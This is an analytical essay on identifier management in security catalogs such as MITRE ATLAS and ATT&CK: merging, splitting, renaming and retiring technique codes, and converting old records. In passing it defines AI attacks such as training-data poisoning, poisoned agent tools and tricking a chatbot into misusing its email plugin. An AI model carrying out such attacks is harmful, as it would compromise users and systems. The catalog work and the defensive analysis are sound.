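D3FEND, MITRE's catalog of defences, also lists the attacks in ATLAS. On 24 August 2026, more than two weeks after MITRE released the July data on GitHub, D3FEND still listed AML.T0019 (*Publish Poisoned Datasets*) and AML.T0058 (*Publish Poisoned Models*). On 26 August it still listed AML.T0104 (*Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool*). All three had their old names and definitions, with no sign that MITRE had retired them. D3FEND listed no defences against any of the three, so these entries contained no outdated advice on defence.

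The table shows what the reader of an old report would find when looking up AML.T0019.

| Where the reader looks | What the reader finds |
|---|---|
| ATLAS release 2026.07 | no entry and no redirect |
| D3FEND, 24 August 2026 | the old name and definition, without a successor |
| PromptRiskDB, copy from May 2026 | the old definition, three defences and one case |
| Vectra AI's guide | a statement that AML.T0115 replaced it |

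The outdated copies are more useful than the current catalog for finding out what the old report meant. Only Vectra AI's guide connects the old code to the new one, and the reader has to find that guide first. Searching the July release for the old name, "Publish Poisoned Datasets", doesn't help because the release no longer contains it.

Some references stayed valid because they were less precise. OWASP published its 2026 list on 3 August, after the date on the new ATLAS data but before that data was released on GitHub. According to Vectra AI, the list's appendix links data and model poisoning to ATLAS tactics without citing techniques. MITRE did not change the tactic for publishing poisoned files, so the appendix needed no correction. If OWASP had cited AML.T0019, its list would have pointed to a missing entry within days. However, citing only tactics gives readers less help finding the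 particular attack.

### Overlaps that editors should keep

Overlapping entries do not always need to be merged. An investigator who finds a malicious tool in a company's AI agent could use several ATLAS codes. The attacker published the tool (AML.T0115.002), the company took it in through its supply chain (AML.T0010.005), the agent ran it (AML.T0011.002), and the tool's hidden code continued to influence the agent (AML.T0110.001). These codes represent different steps, which different people can stop. A single code for malicious tools would be easier to choose, but a report that used it would not show where the defence failed.

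Editors can handle such overlaps by stating where one entry ends and the next begins. In July, MITRE did this for two entries about the data that agents receive from tools. If an attacker plants false data in a database and a harmless tool retrieves it, the code is AML.T0099, AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning. If the tool itself is malicious and returns manipulated results, the code is AML.T0110.002, Runtime Response. This leaves every existing code in place, though an analyst who sees only the false data may not know which case applies.

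### Keeping an old code or issuing a new one

When entries are true duplicates, the merged entry should keep one of the old codes. It covers exactly what each old entry covered, so records that use the kept code stay correct and only the others need converting. With a new code, everyone would have to convert their records for no benefit.

Merging entries that differ needs more care. If one entry already includes the other, the editors can merge the narrower one into the broader one, which keeps its code and meaning. If neither includes the other, as with poisoned datasets and poisoned models, the merged entry covers more than any of the old codes did, so keeping one of those codes would change its meaning.

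Suppose MITRE had widened AML.T0019 to cover datasets, models and tools. In the first half of 2026, a hypothetical company recorded 12 cases under AML.T0019, 30 under AML.T0058 and 3 under AML.T0104. If the attacks continued at the same rate, the company would record 45 cases under the wider AML.T0019 in the second half. Its chart would show nearly four times as many poisoned datasets, although the attacks had not increased. With a new code, the old series would stop and another would begin, which would at least prompt someone to ask why.

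Keeping an old code means that fewer records need converting, especially if the code has been in use for years. The techniques numbered immediately before and after AML.T0019 date from May 2021, so people had probably been copying that code for about five years. AML.T0104, the entry for poisoned agent tools, probably appears in fewer records, because Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* says that MITRE added it only in February 2026. Still, a stale code is easier to find and repair than one whose meaning has changed, provided that the editors publish a redirect. MITRE was right to issue a new code, but it published no redirects, so users had to work out the replacements themselves.

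Without the dotted format of ATLAS codes, MITRE could also have created AML.T0115 as a new parent and placed the three existing techniques under it with their codes unchanged. The July release, like ATT&CK's data, also stores each sub-technique's parent as a separate link. If MITRE had relied on that link alone, AML.T0019 could have kept its number as a narrower entry under AML.T0115, and D3FEND's entries would have needed only small changes to their definitions.

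## Splitting and redefining entries

When editors merge entries, software can update old records because each old code has one destination. After a split, an old code has two or more possible destinations, and the records that use it often don't show which is right. Suppose editors split X-12, prompt injection, into X-70 for text a user types and X-71 for text the model finds in a document. A hospital has filed 40 incidents under X-12. If it moves them all to X-70, some will be misfiled, and if it files each one under both codes, it will count 80 incidents. To sort them correctly, someone has to read all 40 reports, and some won't include the source of the text.

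Editors can assign codes in three ways when they split an entry:

- They can retire the old code and issue a new one for each part. Every old record is then visibly out of date.
- They can keep the old code for one part. Old records then look current, although some of them belong to the other part.
- They can keep the old code as a broader parent and put the parts under it. Old records then stay correct but are less precise than new ones.

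The biologists' type rule would determine which part of a split entry keeps the old code, but not which part each old record belongs to. MITRE used all three methods in version 19 of ATT&CK, released on 28 April 2026.

### Why MITRE split Defense Evasion

The tactic Defense Evasion, TA0005, had become very broad. It covered both scrambling code to get past antivirus software and uninstalling the antivirus software. MITRE also cross-listed techniques from other tactics under it if they helped an attacker get around defences.

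MITRE announced the split about six months ahead, at its ATT&CKCon conference. *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic*, an article by the security software company D3 Security, reports MITRE's reasoning that a tactic is supposed to be a goal, but attackers evade defences throughout an attack, whatever their goal at the time. MITRE published its full rationale in March 2026 and replaced the old tactic with two narrower ones in April.

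| | Defense Evasion | Stealth | Defense Impairment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | TA0005 until April 2026 | TA0005 since then | TA0112 |
| Attacker's goal | avoid detection | pass for normal activity | stop defenders from seeing or trusting what is happening |
| State of the security tools | working or disabled | working but fooled | disabled, altered or fed false data |
| Example | both of the examples to the right | giving malware the name of a system file | switching off the firewall |

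MITRE's *Stealth* limits the tactic to concealment "without modifying security controls". Separating it from Defense Impairment is useful because the two kinds of attack need different responses. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026) recommends investigating a Stealth alert to confirm that the activity is malicious. After a Defense Impairment alert, it recommends containing the attack at once and checking that the affected tools still work.

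### The code that stayed

D3 Security's earlier article described a plan to deprecate TA0005 (Defense Evasion) in favour of two new tactics. In the release, Stealth kept TA0005 and only Defense Impairment got a new code. This changed the code's meaning, though it isn't quite reuse for an unrelated entry, since most of what Stealth covers also belonged to Defense Evasion.

Suppose a bank's security software raises 100 alerts a month tagged TA0005, of which 60 concern hiding and 40 concern disabled security tools. The bank updates its rules in May, and the alerts about disabled tools move to TA0112. Its monthly count for TA0005 drops from 100 to 60, and a manager who doesn't know about the split could conclude that attacks had fallen by 40%.

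Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for users of the company's security monitoring software, explains why the old data remains mixed. The software stores a copy of the rule's tactic in each alert, so changing a rule affects only later alerts. A search for TA0005 can therefore return old alerts about disabled firewalls alongside new ones about hidden files. Elastic suggests searching for both TA0005 and TA0112 to keep a continuous view. The combined search closely but not exactly matches the old tactic, because MITRE moved a few techniques to other tactics, such as Execution and Lateral Movement.

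Elastic's users can still tell the old alerts from the new because the software stores the tactic's name as well as its code. An alert labelled "TA0005, Defense Evasion" has the old meaning, and one labelled "TA0005, Stealth" has the new one. An organisation that saved only the code needs to know both the date of the alert and when someone updated the rule.

Elastic updates the rules it supplies, but customers have to update the rules they wrote themselves. Elastic tells them to decide whether the attacker in each rule is avoiding detection or disabling a control. Some cases are hard to decide. For example, an attacker who signs malware with a stolen certificate gets it past a check that is working normally, which sounds like Stealth, but MITRE lists Code Signing under Defense Impairment. MITRE lists some techniques under both tactics because attackers can have both aims.

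Keeping TA0005 saves little work for anyone who wants accurate records. The best argument for keeping it is that rules about hiding still have a correct tag without being changed, but someone has to check which tactic each old rule belongs to. Elastic's software therefore flags every rule that uses the old Defense Evasion tactic, including those that will end up under TA0005 again. If MITRE had issued two new codes, users would have had to do the same checking, but no one could have mistaken an unchecked rule for a checked one.

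Copies outside MITRE also keep the old meaning. CISA's *Credential Access (TA0006)*, a page from the US cybersecurity agency, describes TA0005 as Defense Evasion with the definition MITRE used before the split. MITRE also still uses the name Defense Evasion for a separate mobile phone tactic, TA0030, which it did not split.

### How MITRE replaced T1562

MITRE was more careful with the technique Impair Defenses, T1562. According to MITRE's *Impair Defenses* (2020), the technique covered interference with firewalls, antivirus software and logging, as well as acts such as blocking users from logging out. In version 19 MITRE revoked T1562 and its 12 sub-techniques, which in ATT&CK means retiring each one and linking it to a replacement. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* lists the replacements.

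| Old code | What it covered | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| T1562 | impairing defences in general | T1685 |
| T1562.001 | disabling security tools | T1685 |
| T1562.002 | disabling Windows event logs | T1685.001 |
| T1562.003 | preventing command history logging | T1690 |
| T1562.004 | disabling a system firewall | T1686 |
| T1562.006 | blocking the signals that security tools collect | T1685 |
| T1562.007 | disabling a cloud firewall | T1686.001 |
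| T1562.008 | disabling cloud logs | T1685.002 |
| T1562.009 | restarting in safe mode to avoid security tools | T1688 |
| T1562.010 | forcing a system to use an older, weaker feature | T1689 |
| T1562.011 | faking the status of security tools | T1685.003 |
| T1562.012 | disabling the Linux audit system | T1685.004 |
| T1562.013 | disabling a network device's firewall | T1686.002 |

Software can follow most of these links without help. For example, a rule tagged T1562.009 can be retagged T1688 without changing its meaning. The broad code T1562 is harder to convert because an analyst could have used it for any of the attacks in the table. If she used it for a disabled firewall, the link leads to T1685 (Disable or Modify Tools), but the right entry is T1686. The split therefore caused much less trouble for analysts who had picked the most specific code available.

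MITRE defined T1685 broadly enough to include impairing defences in general, so it is a reasonable destination for leftover cases. MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026) includes the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, in which the attackers lowered a computer's internet security settings. But a single link can't show that a person needs to check the result. The Gene Ontology's file format has two fields for this. Editors put a successor in "replaced_by" if software can safely substitute it, and possible successors in "consider" if a person has to choose. With the same fields, MITRE could have linked T1562.009 to T1688 as a replacement and listed T1685, T1686, T1688, T1689 and T1690 as candidates for T1562.

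MITRE also changed the tactic on the revoked entries from Defense Evasion to Stealth, even though it put their replacements under Defense Impairment. This looks like a bulk substitution. A program that reads the tactic from the old entry will classify a disabled firewall as an attempt to hide.

MITRE split another technique by keeping its code for one part and giving the other a new one. T1211, Exploitation for Defense Evasion, covered attackers who used a software flaw to bypass security features or disable security software. T1211 is now called Exploitation for Stealth. MITRE's *Exploitation for Defense Impairment* (2026) describes the new T1687, which covers attackers who use a flaw to disable or bypass protections. D3 Security tells users to check each rule tagged T1211 and decide which of the two techniques it now belongs to.

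MITRE put its new sub-technique for Windows firewalls, T1686.003, under the parent technique T1686. A team that converted an old Windows firewall rule from T1562.004 to T1686 therefore already has a correct mapping, and can move the rule to the narrower code later.

### What users received

MITRE published the split with a blog post on how to use the new tactics, a changelog for people and another for software. D3 Security recommends starting with MITRE's crosswalk, a file that lists which techniques moved, merged or received new codes, and that users can filter to find the ones that need attention. D3 Security also advises searching rules, dashboards and automated responses for TA0005 and T1562, and briefing analysts on the difference between hiding from defences and breaking them.

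These aids did not reach every catalog that refers to ATT&CK, even among MITRE's own. In July 2026, the ATLAS entry for the tactic Defense Evasion (AML.TA0007) still linked to TA0005. MITRE had last edited the ATLAS entry in April 2025. Someone who follows the link arrives at Stealth, with no explanation of why the names differ.

The link may be nearly right by chance, because MITRE describes the ATLAS tactic as avoiding detection by security software that uses AI, such as malware detectors, which is closer to Stealth than to Defense Impairment. But it is unclear which tactic covers an attacker who switches off such a detector. To repair the link, MITRE would have to decide whether its ATLAS tactic includes disabling defences. If it does, the entry needs links to both ATT&CK tactics. If it doesn't, MITRE could mark Stealth as the closest match.

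### Three rewritten entries in ATLAS

MITRE has also rewritten ATLAS entries without splitting them.

In September 2025, MITRE renamed AML.T0053 from LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation. The entry had described attackers who used access to a language model to compromise its connected plugins, for example to run commands or read private data. It now describes attackers who use access to an AI agent to run the tools available to it. Most old cases still fit the new definition. For example, an attacker who tricked a chatbot into forwarding a user's emails through its email plugin invoked a tool.

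The old name could also have led an analyst to use the code for an attack that altered the plugin itself, which now belongs under AML.T0110, AI Agent Tool Poisoning. MITRE's release notes listed the rename among updates to existing techniques and gave the old name, but did not explain which cases might have moved. The same release introduced 15 new techniques and sub-techniques, so one more code would have added little burden.

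MITRE renamed AML.T0020 from "Poison Training Data" to "Training Data Poisoning". *Poison Training Data* defines the technique as modifying a model's training data or its labels to plant a weakness that the attacker can trigger later. The new name doesn't change which cases the entry covers.

When a definition is ambiguous, even a clarification can change how people use the code. Suppose an attacker doesn't alter existing data but puts false pages on a website, knowing that a developer will collect them for training. One analyst might count this as modifying the dataset, while another might not. If MITRE clarified that added data counts, the first analyst would keep using the code as before, but the second would start applying it to cases she used to leave out.

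AML.T0110, *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, changed the most. D3FEND's copy of the entry covers only harmless tools that are already installed in an agent's environment and that an attacker then compromises. MITRE has since widened the ATLAS entry to include newly published tools, which can be malicious from the start. If a company installs a tool that was malicious from the start, the case belongs under AML.T0110 in ATLAS but not in D3FEND, although both sites are MITRE's.

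### When a rewrite needs a new code

Catalog editors could use one of three tests to decide whether a rewritten entry should get a new code:

- Under a wording test, any change to the name or definition requires a new code.
- Under a coverage test, a new code is necessary only if some case enters or leaves the entry.
- Under an exclusion test, a new code is necessary only if a case that used to fit no longer does.

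The table applies each test to the three ATLAS entries and to two entries that MITRE changed in version 19 of ATT&CK. "Yes" means that the test requires a new code.

| Entry | Wording test | Coverage test | Exclusion test | What MITRE did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0020, renamed Training Data Poisoning | yes | no, for the new name alone | no | kept the code |
| AML.T0110, widened to new tools | yes | yes | no | kept the code |
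| AML.T0053, changed from plugins to agent tools | yes | yes | arguable | kept the code |
| TA0005, narrowed to Stealth | yes | yes | yes | kept the code |
| T1656, Impersonation | no | no | no | issued T1684.001 |

For the last two entries, MITRE did the opposite of what all the tests require. Stealth kept the code of a broader tactic, though it should have received a new one under even the most lenient test. Impersonation, the technique of posing as a trusted person, got a new code although its name and the text of its definition stayed the same. Its code changed because MITRE had placed it under a new parent, Social Engineering, and the dotted format ties a technique's code to its parent.

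For AML.T0053, the exclusion test depends on whether the old entry covered attacks that altered a plugin. Editors could settle such questions by looking at how people used the code. They could ask two analysts to classify a sample of recorded cases under both the old and new definitions, then check whether any case's classification changed.

The exclusion test is appealing because widening an entry leaves every old incident correctly filed. But people also use codes to describe what a product can detect, and widening an entry can make those descriptions false. For example, a security product might take a digital fingerprint of each tool at installation and raise an alarm if the tool later changes. Under the old definition of AML.T0110, the vendor could reasonably say that the product covers the attack. The wider definition also includes tools that were already malicious when installed, which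 the product misses because they never change. The vendor's claim is now too broad, even though neither the product nor the text of the claim has changed.

Narrowing an entry has the opposite effect. A product that detected everything under the old Defense Evasion would still detect everything under Stealth, except techniques MITRE added later, but some old incidents would now have the wrong code. Neither kind of change is safe for all users, which is a good reason to prefer the coverage test.

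### Too many new codes

The main objection to a strict test is that it would create too many new codes. When MITRE replaced "ML" with "AI" in its technique names, a test based on wording would have required a new code for every renamed technique. Users would have had to update their records for a change of name alone, and each new code would have interrupted a series of counts that were still comparable.

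MITRE's release notes provide a rough estimate of the burden of issuing new codes. ATT&CK's section on company networks has 106 data components, which are kinds of evidence that defenders can collect, such as records of new files. MITRE gives each entry a version number, which it raises by a large step for a major change, a small step for a minor change, and not at all for a patch such as a corrected typo. In April 2026 it listed 10 major changes, 14 minor changes and 2 patches among the data components, and in October it listed 13 minor changes and 20 patches. If every edit had required a new code, MITRE would have issued 59 in the two releases, more than half the number of data components. If only major changes had required one, it would have issued 10.

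The coverage test produces fewer codes than the wording test but could still be a nuisance, because almost any clarification will affect some unusual case. The OBO Foundry, which sets common rules for biological catalogs including the Gene Ontology, uses a looser version. Editors may reword a definition, but if the change would substantially alter what the term refers to, they must create a new term with a new identifier. Two editors could disagree about what counts as "substantially" for AML.T0053. TA0005 would clearly need a new code, and AML.T0020 would keep its own. AML.T0110 would probably need a new one, because malicious new tools are a large and distinct group of cases.

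Editors can often add an entry instead of widening an existing one. For example, MITRE could have kept AML.T0110 for installed tools that attackers alter, issued a separate code for tools that were malicious from the start, and added a broader entry covering both. Existing records and product claims would have stayed correct, and users who didn't care about the difference could have used the broader code.

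Version numbers can warn users of changes too small to need a new code, but only if editors use them consistently. In April MITRE raised the technique Delay Execution from version 1.0 to 2.0 without changing its definition, because its tactic had changed from Defense Evasion to Stealth. A user who checked every major change would have compared two identical definitions. Individual entries in MITRE's ATLAS have creation and modification dates but no version numbers.

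A sentence explaining which cases a change affects would help users more than a number or a date. For AML.T0110, MITRE could write that since release 2026.07 the entry has also covered tools that were malicious when their makers published them. An analyst who sees a jump in AML.T0110 cases that summer would then know to separate the newly covered cases from the rest before reporting an increase in attacks.

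## Retiring entries without losing them

Merges and splits leave behind codes that nobody should use for new records. Editors also retire entries that turn out to be mistaken or that no longer fit the catalog's scope. Old reports still cite these codes, so deleting an entry also deletes the explanation of what those reports meant. Editors can instead leave a tombstone, a permanent record at the retired code.

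### Deprecated, revoked, rejected, disputed and deleted

ATT&CK's release notes define three ways to retire an entry. MITRE revokes an entry when another one replaces it, and deprecates an entry that is no longer in use and has no replacement. A deleted entry no longer appears in the data files. Software can swap a revoked code for its successor and flag a deprecated one for a person to review. If a code has no entry, the software can't determine whether MITRE deleted the entry or an analyst mistyped the code.

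MITRE hasn't always followed these definitions. In October 2022 it decided that seven of its entries for groups of attackers each described a single campaign, so it deprecated them and created campaign entries to replace them. A program that treats "deprecated" as "no replacement" would miss the new entries.

CWE uses "deprecated" more broadly. A retired weakness keeps its number and its page, with DEPRECATED in the title and an explanation below. CWE-132 was a duplicate, and its notice refers readers to CWE-170. CWE-217 had mixed several weaknesses together, so its notice lists both CWE-766 and CWE-767. MITRE retired CWE-365, which described a supposed flaw in how programs choose between branches, because it found no documented case and concluded that it had probably misread its source. A program that checks only the status can't tell these cases apart, though a person can by reading the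 notices.

In CVE, a rejected number stays on the public list so that people can see it is invalid. The CNA may have assigned it twice, assigned it by mistake, or reserved it and never used it. The record has a field for the reason and another for any replacement numbers, but it no longer includes the original description, so someone who finds the number in an old advisory has to look for an earlier copy of the record to learn which flaw it referred to.

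A CVE record tagged as disputed remains in force. The tag means that someone, often the supplier, denies that the problem is a vulnerability, and the programme takes no side. For example, CVE-2020-19909 describes an integer overflow in the download tool curl that occurs when a user sets a delay of several weeks between retries. Curl's developers said the bug had no security impact, and the record is still public with the tag and a note on the disagreement. Catalogs of AI flaws will probably need a similar status because vendors disagree so much about jailbreaks and hallucinations.

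| Status | Catalog | Should people use the code for new records? | What remains at the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoked | ATT&CK | no | a link to the replacement |
| Deprecated | ATT&CK | no | a notice, usually with the reason |
| Deprecated | CWE | no | a notice, often with one or more replacements |
| Rejected | CVE | no | the reason and sometimes a replacement, without the old description |
| Disputed | CVE | yes, with caution | the full record and a tag |
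| Deleted | any | no | nothing |

### What a tombstone should hold

When MITRE closed PRE-ATT&CK in October 2020, it deprecated every entry and added a pointer to each. MITRE's *Attack Pattern*, a copy of ATT&CK data, includes the result for T1393, which concerned attackers who submit test programs to phone app stores to probe their security checks. In the notice, MITRE explains that it merged the content into the section on company networks, and links to the part that replaced it and to the old page in version 7. The original definition follows. This is a good tombstone, except that the replacement link leads to a whole chart of techniques, so the reader still has to find the right one.

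MITRE adopted a rule in July 2020 that the first paragraph of a deprecated entry should in most cases explain why the entry was retired.

A tombstone needs the old name and definition so that readers can interpret old reports. It needs the date or release of the change so that they can tell whether a report came before or after it. It should also give the reason, any replacement, and whether the replacement covers exactly the same cases. The table shows what tombstones could contain for AML.T0045, an ATLAS code that no longer leads to an entry, and for T1574.002, an ATT&CK sub-technique that MITRE revoked in April 2025.

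| Field | AML.T0045 | T1574.002 |
|---|---|---|
| Old name | ML Intellectual Property Theft | DLL Side-Loading |
| Old definition | stealing models or data to cause the owner economic harm | placing a malicious library file where a legitimate program will load it |
| Retired | between March 2022 and November 2024 | April 2025 |
| Reason | moved under AML.T0048, External Harms | merged with a similar technique |
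| Replacement | AML.T0048.004 | T1574.001 |
| Exact? | yes | no, the replacement is broader |

Software can therefore convert AML.T0045 automatically, but converting T1574.002 would lose the distinction between side-loading and other ways to make a program load the wrong library.

### The gaps in ATLAS

Apart from the three codes that MITRE merged in July 2026, eleven technique numbers between AML.T0016 and AML.T0115 have no entry in MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2026). They are 0022, 0023, 0026, 0027, 0028, 0030, 0032, 0033, 0038, 0039 and 0045. The release contains no notice for any of them, so a reader can't tell which ones MITRE retired and which it never published.

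MITRE listed 36 techniques in the data behind the ATLAS website on 31 March 2022, and only one of them, AML.T0045, has a code among the eleven. MITRE's *AI Intellectual Property Theft*, the D3FEND page for AML.T0048.004, repeats the AML.T0045 definition almost word for word, with "AI" in place of "ML". MITRE also updated its own cross-references but left no redirect from the old code. Its entry on extracting a model linked to AML.T0045 in 2022 and to AML.T0048.004 by November 2024.

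The technique got a new code when it moved, though its definition didn't need to change. The dotted format ties a technique's code to its parent, and the technique now had a parent. The same thing happened to PowerShell in ATT&CK.

The other ten numbers were probably never public. MITRE may have assigned them to drafts that it dropped before the launch, or left them spare. However, MITRE could in principle have published one of the ten and withdrawn it before March 2022. Its release notes from the first year, *June 2021* (2021) and *October 2021* (2021), both give a total of 30 techniques without listing their codes, so they don't rule this out.

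MITRE has filled such gaps before. AML.T0020 and AML.T0024 date from May 2021, but AML.T0021, Establish Accounts, dates from January 2022. AML.T0037 had no entry in March 2022 and is now Data from Local System. Filling a gap is harmless if nobody has ever seen the number, but people outside MITRE can't check that. If a new technique appeared as AML.T0022, an analyst would have to ask whether older reports used the code for something else. The CVE programme avoids this doubt by giving unused numbers a public record, typically with a note that the CNA never used them. A one-line note in the ATLAS data could do the same for all ten missing numbers.

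The July release also has a broken link. The entry for Generative AI, AML.T0016.002, lists ways attackers can use language models and similar tools. Two of these, generating deepfakes and generating malicious commands, each link to their own technique. The text "create_internal_link(undefined)" appears before them in place of a name.

According to MITRE's *ATLAS Data*, the guide to the data repository, scripts generate the published file from templates. The stray text looks like an instruction to insert a link, which the scripts failed to carry out. The programming language JavaScript uses "undefined" for a missing value, so some program had probably already lost the target's code by the time the scripts ran.

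The entry doesn't show what the link once pointed to. The surrounding words suggest another kind of content that attackers generate, such as malware. AML.T0045 would make little sense there, and the content of the other ten missing numbers is unknown. The link may equally have pointed to a technique that MITRE planned but never released. If every number had a permanent record, the scripts could at least have linked to a tombstone, and a simple check could have stopped the release when a link had no target.

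### Why a retired code must stay retired

Suppose MITRE gave the number AML.T0045 to a new technique for cloning voices. A company's 2022 report of a stolen model would then appear to be about a cloned voice. The company's software would accept the code as current, whereas today it would report a missing entry. Reuse is also unnecessary, since ATLAS has thousands of numbers left.

ATLAS has come close to reusing an identifier, AML.T0017. In March 2022 the entry was named Develop Adversarial ML Attack Capabilities and covered attackers who build their own attacks on models. It is now named Develop Capabilities and also covers work such as setting up websites with adversarial information. The old text moved to a new sub-technique, AML.T0017.000. Older records that cite AML.T0017 are still correct because the broader entry includes what they describe. However, MITRE gives October 2023 as the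 entry's creation date. A reader who trusts that date would conclude that a 2022 report couldn't have cited the code, and might wrongly change the citation.

The sub-technique AML.T0018.001 kept its original date of May 2021 but changed more. It used to be Inject Payload, in which an attacker adds a payload to a model file that detects a trigger and then bypasses the model. It is now Modify AI Model Architecture, which includes adding or removing a model's layers. Some old cases still fit, such as those where the attacker inserted a second network that takes over when the trigger appears. But if the payload was ordinary malicious code, Embed Malware (AML.T0018.002), which MITRE created in April 2025, may be a better match. A tombstone for Inject Payload that named both candidates would have let analysts sort their old cases.

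### Bringing entries back

Retirement should be reversible because editors sometimes change their minds. Android's accessibility features let an app read the screen and press buttons for a user with a disability, and malware can use them to steal passwords. MITRE had a mobile technique for this abuse and deprecated it in version 7 of ATT&CK, in July 2020. The notice referred readers to techniques for capturing input, injecting input and showing fake prompts, which describe what the attacker achieves rather than the feature the attacker abuses. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025) reports that the technique returned in version 18, in October 2025.

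A year later, in version 20, MITRE brought back another mobile technique, Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means, which had last appeared in version 11 in 2022. Both revivals were simple because MITRE had kept the old entries and hadn't given their codes to anything else. Biologists keep old names for the same reason. In the invented example of the beetle *Aus ruber*, the name returned to use after forty years as a synonym.

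A revived code still has a gap in its history. An analyst who charts accessibility abuse from 2018 to 2026 might see cases fall to zero in 2020 and reappear in late 2025, because analysts filed the cases in between under the three other techniques. The revived entry should therefore give the dates when it was out of use and the codes people used instead. Reversing a merge is harder. If MITRE decided to separate DLL side-loading again, it could restore the code at once, but anyone who had overwritten the old code in their records would have to reread those records to pick out the side-loading cases.

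ATLAS has dropped tactics and later restored them. In October 2021 it had 16 tactics, 14 of them imported by MITRE from ATT&CK, presumably the full set for company networks at the time. By March 2022 it had 12, having dropped Privilege Escalation, Credential Access, Command and Control, and Lateral Movement. All four returned with ATLAS codes between October 2023 and October 2025. Dropping them made sense while few known attacks on AI used these steps. But researchers who compare the tactics in AI attacks over time should know that some are missing from records made between 2022 and 2025 because the catalog did not include them.

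### AVID's legacy records

In 2026 AVID, the AI vulnerability database, had old records that were still accurate but no longer fitted its scope. According to Majumdar's *What's New in AVID*, the database used to cover all AI models and systems but now covers only general-purpose ones, such as chatbots, agents, and the tools developers use to build them. AVID kept the older records as legacy entries, with a note that its editors had collected those from before 2025 under the broader scope.

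This is better than deprecating the records, because a biased image classifier from 2022 is still biased. A date is only a rough guide to scope, though. AVID-2025-R0002, which records geopolitical bias in a sentiment classifier, concerns a fairly narrow system but falls after the cutoff. A label on each record would be more reliable than a general note.

The rebuild also changed what AVID's counts measure. It added 277 reports, many of them from CVE records and automated tests of language models, to a public site where Krawczyk and colleagues had found very few. AVID also stopped creating entries of its "vulnerability" type, because researchers haven't agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. A chart of the two types would show reports rising sharply and new vulnerabilities stopping, but neither change would reflect how often AI systems fail. Majumdar describes the pause as temporary, so AVID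 needs to keep the old vulnerability numbers reserved in case the series resumes.

AVID did much the same with its classification. Its original categories of security, ethics and performance are now one of several schemes in a library, so the labels on older records still have a published meaning.

### The case for deleting entries

A developer who searches for a technique and finds six results, four of them retired, may choose the wrong one. In August 2022 MITRE removed deprecated entries from the search results on the ATT&CK website but kept their pages. The list of PRE-ATT&CK techniques was still online in 2026, with a MITRE warning at the top. People who browse therefore see mainly current entries, and anyone with an old code can still look it up.

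Programs also need to filter out retired entries. Otherwise, they would count retired techniques as current, and tombstones could inflate their totals. A guide to querying ATLAS data from dogesec, which makes threat intelligence software, includes conditions that skip deprecated and revoked entries. MITRE also distributes ATLAS in the exchange format that ATT&CK uses. That format has fields for both statuses, so recording retirements there wouldn't require a new one.

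Keeping retired entries in the list would clutter ATLAS less than ATT&CK. Only four of the ATLAS technique codes missing between AML.T0016 and AML.T0115 are known to have been public. ATT&CK dropped more than a hundred techniques at once when it introduced sub-techniques, so its old entries would have crowded the list without a filter.

Another objection is that people will keep using retired entries while the codes still work. If T1562 leads to a helpful page, a busy team has little reason to stop tagging new alarms with it. A dead link might push the team to update, but it would also leave readers of old reports unable to look up the code. Software can separate the two uses by date, refusing a retired code on a new alarm but still showing the tombstone to someone who opens a report from 2024.

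Deleting text is easiest to justify when the text is harmful. An incident record might accuse the wrong company or publish a victim's address, and keeping the old description in a tombstone would repeat the harm. The editors can remove the description and keep the number, the date and a general reason, much as CVE does with rejected records. For an ordinary duplicate, removing the description would only make old reports harder to understand.

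## Carrying old records into a new version

When a catalog changes, people whose rules, reports or datasets use its codes have to convert those records themselves. A careless conversion can be worse than none, because a wrong code from the current version looks correct.

Suppose a bank has 400 alarms with tags from version 18.1 of ATT&CK and wants to move to version 20.1. It can do this in five steps:

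1. Record the version beside every code.
2. Read MITRE's list of changes and pick out those that affect codes the bank uses.
3. Replace a code automatically only if the new entry covers exactly the same cases.
4. Give splits and rewritten definitions to a person.
5. Keep the original code and version next to the new ones.

### Recording the version

ATT&CK versions have two numbers, as MITRE's *Version History* explains. MITRE raises the first with each main release, about twice a year, and the second with small releases that correct typos and data. It also keeps old versions of the website online, so the bank can read the definition its analysts were using, but only if it knows which version that was.

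If a dataset's catalog version wasn't recorded, its codes can give clues. MITRE revoked T1562 (Impair Defenses) in the same release that introduced T1685 (Disable or Modify Tools), so a dataset that contains both must mix codes from different versions.

Version pinning means staying on a stated version until you choose to move. A researcher can do this simply by labeling a whole dataset under one version and naming that version in the paper. It is harder for a security team whose software supplier decides when to change versions. Elastic offers only version 19 codes to customers who create or edit a rule, but customers can leave existing rules on older codes, so the same system can hold rules that use codes from several versions.

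### Reading the list of changes

MITRE publishes each changelog as a page for people and as a JSON file that programs can read. The bank's move from 18.1 to 20.1 takes five steps, passing through 19.0, 19.1, 19.2 and 20.0. *ATT&CK Sync*, a free tool from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, combines such steps to show users the total difference between two versions they choose. It also includes sample spreadsheets that show how to combine the changes with an organisation's own data.

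A total from comparing two versions can miss changes made between them. For example, comparing versions 11 and 20 would not reveal that the revived mobile technique Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means was missing in the years between.

MITRE sorts the changes into categories, and each calls for a different response.

| Category | What the bank should do with a code it has stored |
|---|---|
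| Unchanged or patch | keep it |
| Addition | keep it, and check whether the new entry fits any alarm better |
| Minor version change | keep it after a quick look at the definition |
| Major or other version change | have a person compare the definitions |
| Revocation | follow the link to the replacement and check that it covers the same cases |
| Deprecation | have a person choose another code or none |
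| Deletion | look up the code in the old version of the website |

Many changes need no action. MITRE's *August 2026 Enterprise Updates* (2026), a file for displaying changes on a chart of techniques, lists six techniques, all with patches. It has seven lines because T1546 belongs to two tactics, so a program that counted lines would report one change too many. The comment on each line is "patche", so a program that searched the comments for "patches" would find none. Testing a conversion program on a small release like this can reveal such errors before the program is used on a large one.

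The categories are only a rough filter, since MITRE has given a major version change to an entry whose definition stayed the same. The human-readable changelog page is more precise because it shows the old and new value of every field. The bank can skip differences that concern only the modification date or the list of contributors and look for changes to definitions and tactics.

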